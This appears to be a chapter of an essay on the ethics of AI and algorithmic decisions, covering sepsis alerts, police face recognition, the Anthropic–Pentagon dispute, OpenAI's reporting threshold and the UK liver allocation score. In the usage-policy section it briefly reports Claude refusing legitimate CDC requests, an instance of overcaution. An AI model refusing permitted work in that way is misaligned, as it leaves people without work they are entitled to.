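A 75-year-old patient who refuses sepsis alerts gives up about a 1 in 21 chance of an early warning, and a 25-year-old gives up about a 1 in 400 chance. The real loss is smaller, because doctors would already have suspected sepsis in some of these cases. Refusing also avoids needless treatment after a false alert. Since the patient bears both risks herself, her refusal could be quite reasonable, particularly if antibiotics have made her ill before.

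Staff can easily switch off one patient's alerts if the software allows it. But nurses on a ward with an alarm may come to treat silence as a good sign, and it wouldn't be one for this patient. They could check her more often instead. Suppose the extra checks took 30 minutes a day per patient. If a tenth of Tufts' patients refused, and each stayed for just one day, the checks would take about 1,600 hours over the 11 weeks of the study, five times as long as dealing with all the false alerts. A hospital could do this for a few patients but not for thousands, so it might honour the refusal without promising extra checks.

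Her refusal needn't make the alarm less accurate for anyone else, because the model scores each patient separately. It could affect others only if she also withdrew her record from the data the hospital uses to test or retrain the model. One missing record would hardly matter, and if a tenth of patients withdrew at random, the margins of error would grow by only about 5%. Withdrawals would matter more if they came mostly from one group. Only about 54 of the Tufts patients under 34 developed sepsis, so if many young people withdrew, the hospital would know little about how well the alarm worked for them.

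Before switching anything off, a nurse should ask what the woman objects to. If she fears needless antibiotics, she can keep the alarm and refuse the drugs, as patients are generally entitled to do. If she dislikes a company handling her records, silencing the alerts may not help, because the software may still read those records. If she doesn't want a machine to judge her, the hospital should explain the risk and respect her answer. It should have this conversation early, since sepsis can cause confusion and she may be unable to change her mind later.

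### Why consent fails on the street

Police can't ask for consent in the same way, because a man wanted for assault would say no, and a camera that scanned only volunteers would find almost nobody on the watchlist. Wanted people would also use a right to opt out. To leave objectors out, the software would have to recognise them, so the police would need to keep pictures of their faces and scan everyone to find them.

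The Metropolitan Police give notice of facial recognition by putting up temporary signs near their cameras, as shown in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). But people may see a sign too late to avoid the cameras. The BBC's Sonja Jessup, who let police add her photograph to a watchlist to demonstrate the system, writes in *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* that the cameras had flagged her before she spotted the sign.

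Even a well-placed sign gives little choice to someone who has to get to work, and less still on the London Underground, where British Transport Police have been testing live face-scanning cameras at several stations. The headline of TechRadar's *London Underground is trialing live face scanning from today* also promises advice on avoiding them. That advice is as useful to wanted people as to commuters who object. If police put signs further from the cameras and marked another route, both groups could use that route.

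Notice is still worth giving, even though most people read it only after the scan, if at all. Without it, people whom officers never stopped would have no way of knowing they had anything to complain about. A Metropolitan Police leaflet, for example, explains how the system works and where people can learn about their data protection rights.

### What happens to people who cover their faces

During an early London trial, Identity Week's *Face recognition tech deployed by London's Met Police* reported that passers-by were entitled to avoid the scan. But in 2019, when a man in Romford, east London, hid his face with his hat and jacket as he passed a camera, officers stopped him and he was fined £90.

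Accounts of what followed differ. Police said he had been acting suspiciously, then became aggressive and made threats (Thompson, 2019, *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*). Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, who was there, told The Independent that the officers were the aggressive ones and that they fined him for swearing at them (*Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*). The fine was for disorder, not for covering his face, but he would probably have avoided it if he had let the camera scan him. A police spokesperson said officers were to "use their judgment" about people who avoided the cameras.

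That instruction gives officers a lot of freedom, and a covered face is weak evidence that someone is on the watchlist. Suppose, using invented figures, that one passer-by in 10,000 is on the watchlist, and that half of the people on it cover their faces but only 1% of others do. Out of 20,000 passers-by, about 200 people who aren't on the watchlist would cover their faces, and on average one person who is. If officers stopped everyone with a covered face, about 200 of every 201 stops would be of someone not on the watchlist.

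The right to avoid the cameras means little if police treat avoidance as suspicious. Some wanted people will escape by pulling down a hat if police ignore it, but that seems easier to accept because the Essex cameras missed about half of the watchlisted actors in Chelmsford anyway. Officers could still stop someone for another reason, such as resembling a suspect in a recent robbery.

### When an operator can afford a refusal

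Refusals are easy to accommodate when they mainly affect the person refusing and staff can do the work another way. If a patient doesn't want AI to take notes, her doctor has to do some typing. If a woman doesn't want AI to help read her mammogram, the screening service needs roughly one more reading by a radiologist, which it can provide if it still employs enough of them. A patient who refuses monitoring by an AI sepsis alarm mainly risks her own health. A hospital can honour all of these refusals while few people refuse, and it can prepare for more by keeping some capacity to work without AI.

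Letting people refuse a scan defeats the purpose of a system that looks for people who don't want to be found, and it would put their possible victims at risk. When police scan people who can't refuse, limits on watchlists and locations, and the test of proportionality, have to provide the protection that a patient gets from being able to say no.

Shops fall in between. A shop can't exempt everyone who objects to its cameras, because shoplifters would object too, but a customer who dislikes them can usually buy groceries elsewhere. To do that, she needs a nearby shop without cameras, which becomes harder to find as more shops install them.

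## What AI companies allow their systems to be used for

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hospitals and police forces also depend on what AI developers permit, though they seldom have such public disputes with them.

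### How a developer controls use

A developer's *usage policy* is the set of rules that all its customers accept, though a contract can loosen or tighten them for one customer. The developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, or run a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks them. It can monitor what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for violations and manual checks of projects that keep looking suspicious.

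These controls can block legitimate uses and fail to stop prohibited ones. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix this. A developer's rules also may not apply when a customer buys through another company. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon was able to use OpenAI's models while OpenAI's terms banned military use, because it accessed them through Microsoft's cloud service, which had different policies.

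The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A qualified person must review any diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and the patient must know that AI helped produce it | No tailored advice that requires a licence without a licensed professional's involvement, and no high-stakes medical actions without human review | No automated healthcare decisions that materially harm a person's rights without human supervision |
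| Surveillance | No tracking of people without their consent, including by face recognition | No real-time biometric identification in public places, and no face recognition databases without consent | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent |
| Police work | No decisions or suggestions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge | Only with OpenAI's approval | No separate rule |
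| Exceptions | Contracts with certain government customers | Case by case, for approved partners | Where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, among other grounds |

The three companies broadly agree that a person should stay in charge of medical decisions, but Anthropic's rules can be stricter than the law. A Los Angeles hospital that used Claude to recommend a treatment would have to tell the patient, even if a doctor had checked the recommendation. California's law on AI messages does not require disclosure in that case. Utah waived its rules so that Doctronic's system could eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor. If that system ran on Claude, Anthropic's policy would probably still require one.

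The exceptions matter most for surveillance. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of letting selected government bodies analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping the ban on domestic surveillance. Under OpenAI's policy, customers may "never" use its services for real-time biometric identification in public, but the company may make exceptions to "certain restrictions", which the policy doesn't list. Google's public-benefit exception is so broad that a customer can't tell from the policy what Google would allow.

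None of this affects most of the cameras discussed earlier. Essex Police couldn't build its system on Claude or ChatGPT under the ordinary rules, but it doesn't need to, because it buys face recognition software from Corsight.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the department's promise to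 comply, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the policy by technical means.

In autumn 2025 the department asked to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better test results might resolve the concern about reliability, but a more capable model could also monitor more people, which would make the concern about surveillance worse.

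On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

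Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

### What the courts decided

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no prior chance to respond. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. According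 to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He also wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

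The evidence in the California case makes a sudden shutdown by Anthropic seem far-fetched. It is easier to imagine Anthropic releasing a new version of Claude that refused certain tasks, which it could do even though it can't change a model already in use. But the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it, so they would have a good chance of noticing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In the majority's favour, judges usually give the executive more latitude over national security, and this court had refused in April to suspend the designation partly because the country was in an active military conflict.

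On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based this prediction on the court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Defense Department can bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin's ruling blocks the ban on Claude in the rest of the government and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

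The government has not been consistent either. The day after the designation, a senior defence official emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports cited in the California ruling.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Yet the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected.

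OpenAI says its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own classifiers, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearance to work with the government. This gives OpenAI a way to detect misuse that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI also argues that running only in the cloud keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself.

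The contract's wording is weaker than the red lines. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes these standards as of signing, so the department couldn't avoid them by rewriting its policy. On 2 March the two sides added an explicit ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This closed an important gap, since buying data can be a lawful way to learn a great deal about someone. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

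Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof they would work, which is fair, because the deployment is classified and only a few passages of the contract are public. OpenAI has since published general principles for such work, which it says also apply to its Pentagon contract. The principles do not require a person to approve each use of force, as long as people set the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. That leaves more room for autonomous weapons than a quick reading of the February red line suggests.

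### Who should set the limits

Few people in this dispute deny that a company may decline to sell. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government, accepts this in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It objects when a supplier sells the military something vital and then "reserves control" over lawful uses of it.

This objection appeals to democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei is unelected. If each supplier added its own conditions, the armed forces might be able to plan a strike with one model but not another, for reasons the public had never debated. OpenAI likewise states in its principles that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors".

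Anthropic's supporters can reply that "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to. Officials often decide in secret whether a use is lawful, and courts may not examine it for years. Voters also can't object to surveillance they don't know about. A supplier that sets a condition doesn't overrule the law, since the government can still legislate or buy elsewhere.

The strength of that reply depends on how many alternatives there are. If five companies sell similar models, one company's refusal is an inconvenience. If only one model can do the job, or all five companies refuse together, the refusal works much more like a veto. Hegseth said there were many other suppliers, which makes it hard to see Anthropic's two restrictions as a veto over the military. But having many suppliers also weakens the case for refusing, because another company could do what Anthropic wouldn't.

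### If someone else will do it

Suppose a company thinks a contract will do some harm, h, if it takes part. If it refuses, there is a probability q that a rival takes the contract and does harm r. The expected harm from refusing is q × r, so refusing reduces harm only if:

q < h/r

If a rival would do twice as much harm as the company, refusing reduces the expected harm only if the chance of the rival replacing the company is below 50%. If the rival is equally careful, refusing reduces the expected harm unless replacement is certain.

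In the Pentagon's case q was close to 1. The two companies disagree about whether OpenAI is less careful. But the calculation wrongly treats the contract's terms as fixed. The department accepted the wording on purchased data four days after Anthropic's public refusal, and the controversy may have made it more willing to. Refusal can also encourage others. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

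There is also a moral objection to the argument that someone else will do the work anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. If George turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and develop the weapons sooner. Williams thought it absurd to say that George must obviously take the job, because this ignores the difference between what George does himself and what happens if he refuses. The argument would also excuse nearly anyone who joins in a wrong that many people are willing to commit. It is stronger when a company thinks the work is legitimate but risky, because a careful supplier can then make it safer.

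### Microsoft's withdrawal after deployment

A developer may not learn about a use it forbids until long after the sale. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the Israeli defence ministry was using.

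Microsoft's investigators looked at the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and Microsoft said they did not read the customer's data. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This method is useful for any supplier that promises its customers confidentiality. A hospital wouldn't want its cloud provider to read patients' records to check for misuse, but the provider can already see from billing records how much data the hospital stores and which services it uses.

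Such records don't reveal what the files contain, so someone has to know what to look for. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acted on the phone recordings only after journalists described them. The Guardian also reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so the withdrawal may have inconvenienced the unit more than it limited what the unit could do. Still, it ended Microsoft's part in the storage, which is what George would have cared about.

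### When to report a user to the police

When people use ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both developer and operator, and has to decide what to do about a user who seems dangerous. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account the previous June because of conversations about violence. Staff had considered telling the Canadian police, but the company's test for a report was a credible and imminent plan to hurt others, and they concluded that the conversations didn't show one. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account.

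The company told the Canadian government that it had since loosened the test, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company makes a report. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

This is the same kind of choice as setting a sepsis alarm, including the exchange rate between errors, but with much worse information. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and automated checks flag 10,000 harmless ones along with 90% of those who are planning an attack. Staff then report 1% of the harmless users and two-thirds of the dangerous ones. (All these figures are invented.)

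| Users planning an attack | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 38% |

The checks are equally good in every row, but nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A hospital can count its sepsis cases afterwards, but if OpenAI closes an account and nothing happens, it may not know whether the user was writing a thriller, changed their mind or was stopped by a relative. Missed cases come to light when they make the news, while someone questioned by police because of a false report will probably tell few people. This creates pressure to lower the threshold after each attack, even if it was reasonable.

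A false report can do harm, for example by sending armed police to the home of someone who is mentally ill. People also tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they expect the company to pass these on, some who are frightened by their own violent thoughts will stop asking for help. Therapists in many places are allowed to break confidentiality to protect others from serious danger, but a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions first. Governments could also pressure a company that reads conversations for signs of violence to look for other things, such as plans for an illegal protest.

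However, a report can be useful without proving anything. Police had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, so they could have combined a weak warning from OpenAI with what they already knew. It is impossible to say whether that would have prevented the attack. A low threshold for reporting is also easier to defend if a report leads to a conversation with a trained officer rather than a raid.

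OpenAI could learn how well its threshold works if police told it what became of each report. But the company would then hold police information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

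## Why more facts do not always settle the choice

OpenAI could set its reporting threshold better if it knew what happened to the people it reported. But good records don't end every dispute. The UK's transplant registry covers every organ donor and recipient in the country, and patients, surgeons and statisticians still disagree about who should get the next donated liver.

There are too few donated livers for the patients who need them. NHS Blood and Transplant, the health service body that allocates organs, had 781 people on its liver waiting list at the end of March 2025. In a letter to a coroner, NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) said the pool of potential donors was 18% smaller than before the pandemic and the share of families who consent to donation had fallen from 68% to 59%.

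### How the score ranks patients

Since March 2018, an algorithm has ranked UK patients for most livers donated after brain death. Such donations supply about three-quarters of the country's liver transplants. The algorithm uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how long each patient would live with and without that liver. The difference is the patient's *Transplant Benefit Score*, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation is ordinary statistics, which some people wouldn't call AI, but as with any AI system, its designers have to decide what it should predict.

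The score covers only five years. In NHS Blood and Transplant's definition, it is five-year survival after a transplant minus five-year survival on the list, which works out as:

Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without it

The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival with a new liver, so a patient certain to live for 40 years gets no more credit than one certain to live for five. Researchers calculated the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some details, and compared two age groups.

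| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual blood tests, but the older patients scored nearly twice as high. With a transplant, both groups were expected to live for about 1,600 of the possible 1,826 days, so almost all the difference in scores came from how soon they were expected to die without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to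 join the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

Waiting times changed too. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the algorithm, that gap grew to 156 days.

The designers chose five years because that was as long as their data covered. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the launch, that this would understate what younger people gain.

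The health service replies that the scheme saves lives. Its chief nurse for transplants, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the list fell and survival after joining it rose, while survival after a transplant got no worse.

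That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the UK introduced the score at the same time as it moved from regional to national offering, and either change could have saved lives. The improvement has also been uneven. Before 2018, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The shortage of donors may explain the worse years.

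### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue about the liver scheme may be disagreeing for quite different reasons, and evidence can remove only some of them.

| Reason for disagreement | In the liver case | Can evidence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Nobody had good data on survival beyond five years | Yes, given time |
| Conflicting interests | Two patients need the same liver | No, though a second liver would |
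| Criteria that can't all be met | The scheme must maximise survival and also be fair | No, though it can show how far they conflict |
| Values with no agreed ranking | Some people put the sickest first, others the most years of life | No |

The model's clearest factual error was predicting that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, as *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) showed. The model used a separate formula for each group, based on different sets of records, so nobody could see the problem by reading either formula alone. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. No theory of fairness supports that result, and the health service revised the formulas in October 2022.

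People's interests can conflict even when they agree on every fact and principle. A 30-year-old and a 66-year-old waiting for a liver can both accept that the sickest should go first, and each can still hope to be offered the next one. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". That is true while livers are scarce, but it does not support the present scheme, because the same objection applies equally to every alternative.

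The official aims of organ allocation can conflict. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* quotes a 2005 legal direction that requires the most effective use of organs, attention to survival rates, and equity. No formula can maximise all three if the patient with most to gain isn't the one with the strongest claim in fairness. The health service tested several versions of the scheme in simulations and says that "the evidence and decisions" pointed to the present one as the best. The simulations could show which version saved most years of life, but not how much unfairness to accept in exchange for them. Similarly, the results on unequal error rates show that some measures of fairness can't all hold at once, but they don't establish which should take priority.

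### Three patients and one liver

Suppose one liver becomes available and would suit any of three patients. (The patients and figures are invented.)

| | Anna, 30 | Ben, 48 | Carol, 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 3 years | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Years of life gained in total | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Years gained within the next five | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Time on the waiting list | 8 months | 30 months | 14 months |

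Anna comes first if the aim is to save the most years of life, Carol if the sickest should go first, and Ben if people should take their turn. Ranking the three by five-year gain gives the same order as ranking them by urgency, much as the critics found with the real score.

Fairness to the young also favours Anna, separately from the years she would gain. On the *fair innings* view, associated with the health economist Alan Williams, everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, and someone who dies at 33 has missed far more of it than someone who dies at 67. This would favour Anna even if she stood to gain only ten years. Another reason, given by the liver surgeon Nigel Heaton, is that younger patients were mostly born with liver disease or developed it early, and did nothing to cause it. But many older patients did nothing to cause theirs either, and a committee would struggle to decide how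 much to penalise past drinking.

Part of the dispute between urgency and total years gained is about facts. If Anna waits, she may get another liver, whereas Carol probably won't live long enough. Suppose Carol has a 10% chance of a later liver and Anna's chance is p. Giving this liver to Carol yields an expected 12 + 30p years, and giving it to Anna yields 30 + 0.1 × 12 = 31.2 years. So even if only years of life matter, Carol should go first if p is above 64%. Among adults who joined the list in 2023–24, 61% had a transplant within a year, and some of the others will have had one since, so Anna's chance could be above or below 64%.

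The sum leaves out two things. Heaton says younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a later transplant less likely to succeed. Also, any liver Anna gets later is one that someone else does not get. The registry could help estimate both effects. If the estimate favoured Carol, supporters of urgency and supporters of total years gained could both choose her, for different reasons. If it favoured Anna, the two groups would choose different patients, and more data would only make their disagreement clearer.

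Extending the five-year horizon would therefore correct the score as a measure of benefit, but some people don't want it to measure benefit. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* favours benefit scores but accepts that there is no consensus on whether benefit should count at all. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the health service to consider giving more weight to years gained beyond five, and also to take account of quality of life on the waiting list, which a score that predicts only survival leaves out. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, said that after a couple of years of waiting they had made a plan to end their life.

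According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, the official review's draft recommendations instead proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, and said the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. A purely needs-based score would ignore Anna's 30 years but might count her pain. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the studies criticising the score, would help lead the changes.

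### Are the options comparable at all?

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people have many genuine goals, such as liberty, equality and security, that these can conflict, and that no formula ranks them in every case. Philosophers call this view *value pluralism*, and it does not imply that values are a matter of taste. Berlin would say that Anna's supporters and Carol's are both right about what matters, and that the health service loses something of value whichever patient it chooses.

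Pluralism doesn't by itself rule out a best answer. A car buyer who cares about both price and safety can still find one car better overall. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz made the stronger claim that some pairs of options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual argument for this is the *small-improvement argument*, applied here to a choice between an urgency scheme, which puts the sickest first, and a lifetime scheme, which puts the largest total gain first.

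1. The urgency scheme is not better overall than the lifetime scheme.
2. The lifetime scheme is not better overall than the urgency scheme.
3. Slightly faster transport of livers would make the urgency scheme a little better than it was.
4. Even with faster transport, the urgency scheme is not better than the lifetime scheme.
5. If the two original schemes were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.
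6. So the original schemes are not equally good, and neither is better.

The claim about ties is hard to deny, since even a grain of sand tips a perfectly balanced pair of scales. Anyone who rejects the argument therefore has to dispute the judgements that neither scheme is better, and philosophers have interpreted those judgements in at least three ways.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that such options can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equal" don't cover all the possibilities. A terrible lifetime scheme that wasted most of its livers would plainly be worse than the urgency scheme. If it were improved by one year of life at a time, it would eventually become the real lifetime scheme. It would be odd if one extra year made two comparable schemes incomparable, so the real schemes must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal,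 Chang concludes that they are related in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. Her argument looks a little like the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap of sand, though eventually it does. The natural objection is that her argument makes the same mistake, which Chang denies.

*Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (Broome 1997) argues that it probably is. On Broome's view, "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and it is neither true nor false that the urgency scheme is better. His argument starts from a principle. If it is false that the urgency scheme is better, but not false that the lifetime scheme is better, then the lifetime scheme has the stronger claim to be better, and so it is better. Raz thinks there is a range of cases in which both claims are simply false. The border of that range would surely be vague, so at the border one claim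 would be false and the other neither true nor false. But Broome's principle would make the second claim true, which is a contradiction, so Raz's kind of case can't exist if the border is vague. Critics reply that having the stronger claim to be better isn't the same as being better.

A third view, which Donald Regan defended in the 1990s, is that one scheme is better but people can't tell which. Someone lifting two suitcases may be unsure which is heavier, and adding a sock to one wouldn't help, but one of them could still be heavier. This is a serious objection, because not knowing which scheme is better would feel the same as there being no answer. But a scale would settle the question about the suitcases, and nobody can describe a discovery about livers or patients that would settle how much urgency matters. There may still be an answer, but the health service can't find it by collecting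 more records.

An operator can act without resolving this debate, although the three views suggest different attitudes. If the schemes are on a par, the operator can commit to either one. If the comparison is vague, the operator can draw a line, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at 18. If there is a hidden best answer, the operator should keep looking and admit that it may have chosen wrongly.

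Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) applied these views to the design of AI systems in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that mathematics alone can't resolve vagueness about what counts as safe or good, and that developers need to hear from the people affected at each stage of the work. The liver score fits their account well. The five-year horizon affected how much each patient's future counted, even though it looked like a technical decision about data. A patient group pointed this out.

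### Why informed people disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls listed several reasons people can disagree without any of them being ignorant, selfish or illogical. He called these the *burdens of judgment*. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations are relevant may weigh them differently. Concepts such as "need" are vague in borderline cases, and people have learned different things from their lives. There are often different kinds of moral considerations on both sides. No institution can make room for every value, so it has to select some.

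All of these apply to allocating donor livers. A surgeon who watches young patients decline for years may weigh time spent waiting differently from a nurse who phones the families of people who died on the waiting list, without either being mistaken. But some disagreements come from ignorance or self-interest, and Rawls's account doesn't excuse someone who hasn't looked at the figures.

Ordinary people show the same spread of opinion in experiments. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier study in which people chose between two kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Across 14 pairs, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time. The researchers put the same pairs to several language models, 60 times each. Each model was much more consistent, departing from its own usual choice only 0.2% to 6% of the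 time. When the researchers added an option such as tossing a coin, the models chose it much less often than people did.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the spread in people's answers comes mostly from differences between people, while 60 answers from one model are more like one person answering 60 times. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o. But consistency would still be a problem if every hospital consulted the same model, because their doctors would all get the same confident answer to a question on which the public is divided. That answer might also differ from most people's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favored patients with fewer dependents, while most people favored those with more. Dickerson and colleagues found that training models on a small set of human decisions made them more likely to express indecision, though still not in the way people do.

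### Why the criteria can't simply vote

An operator cannot always avoid weighing values by taking a majority vote across the criteria. In the example, Anna beats Ben on total years gained and urgency, Ben beats Carol on total years gained and waiting time, and Carol beats Anna on urgency and waiting time. Each patient loses to another on two of the three criteria, so the vote does not determine who should get the liver.

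Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that other voting rules have problems too. His theorem concerns voters, but the same mathematics applies to criteria. With at least three options and a finite number of rankings to combine (two or more), no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If every criterion puts one patient above another, so does the final ranking.
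- The order of any two patients depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way regardless of the others.

A points system is one rule that can fail. Suppose each criterion gives two points to the patient it ranks first, one to the next and none to the last. Anna, Ben and Carol then tie on three points each. Now Dan joins the list. He would gain five years from a transplant, would live 1.5 years without one, and has waited six months, so he ranks behind Carol on every criterion. With four patients, each criterion gives three, two, one and zero points. Carol now has six points, Anna and Ben have five each, and Dan has two, so Carol gets the liver only because a patient with a weaker claim than hers joined the list.

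The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because it applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A rule that uses amounts, such as 30 years against 12, can weight them, add them up and avoid the circle. But someone has to decide how many months of waiting equal a year of life, just as a hospital has to decide how many false alerts equal a missed case of sepsis. It may also be acceptable for one criterion to decide every time. Although a voter with that power would be a dictator, a person who thinks that only years of life matter would be happy for that criterion always to win.

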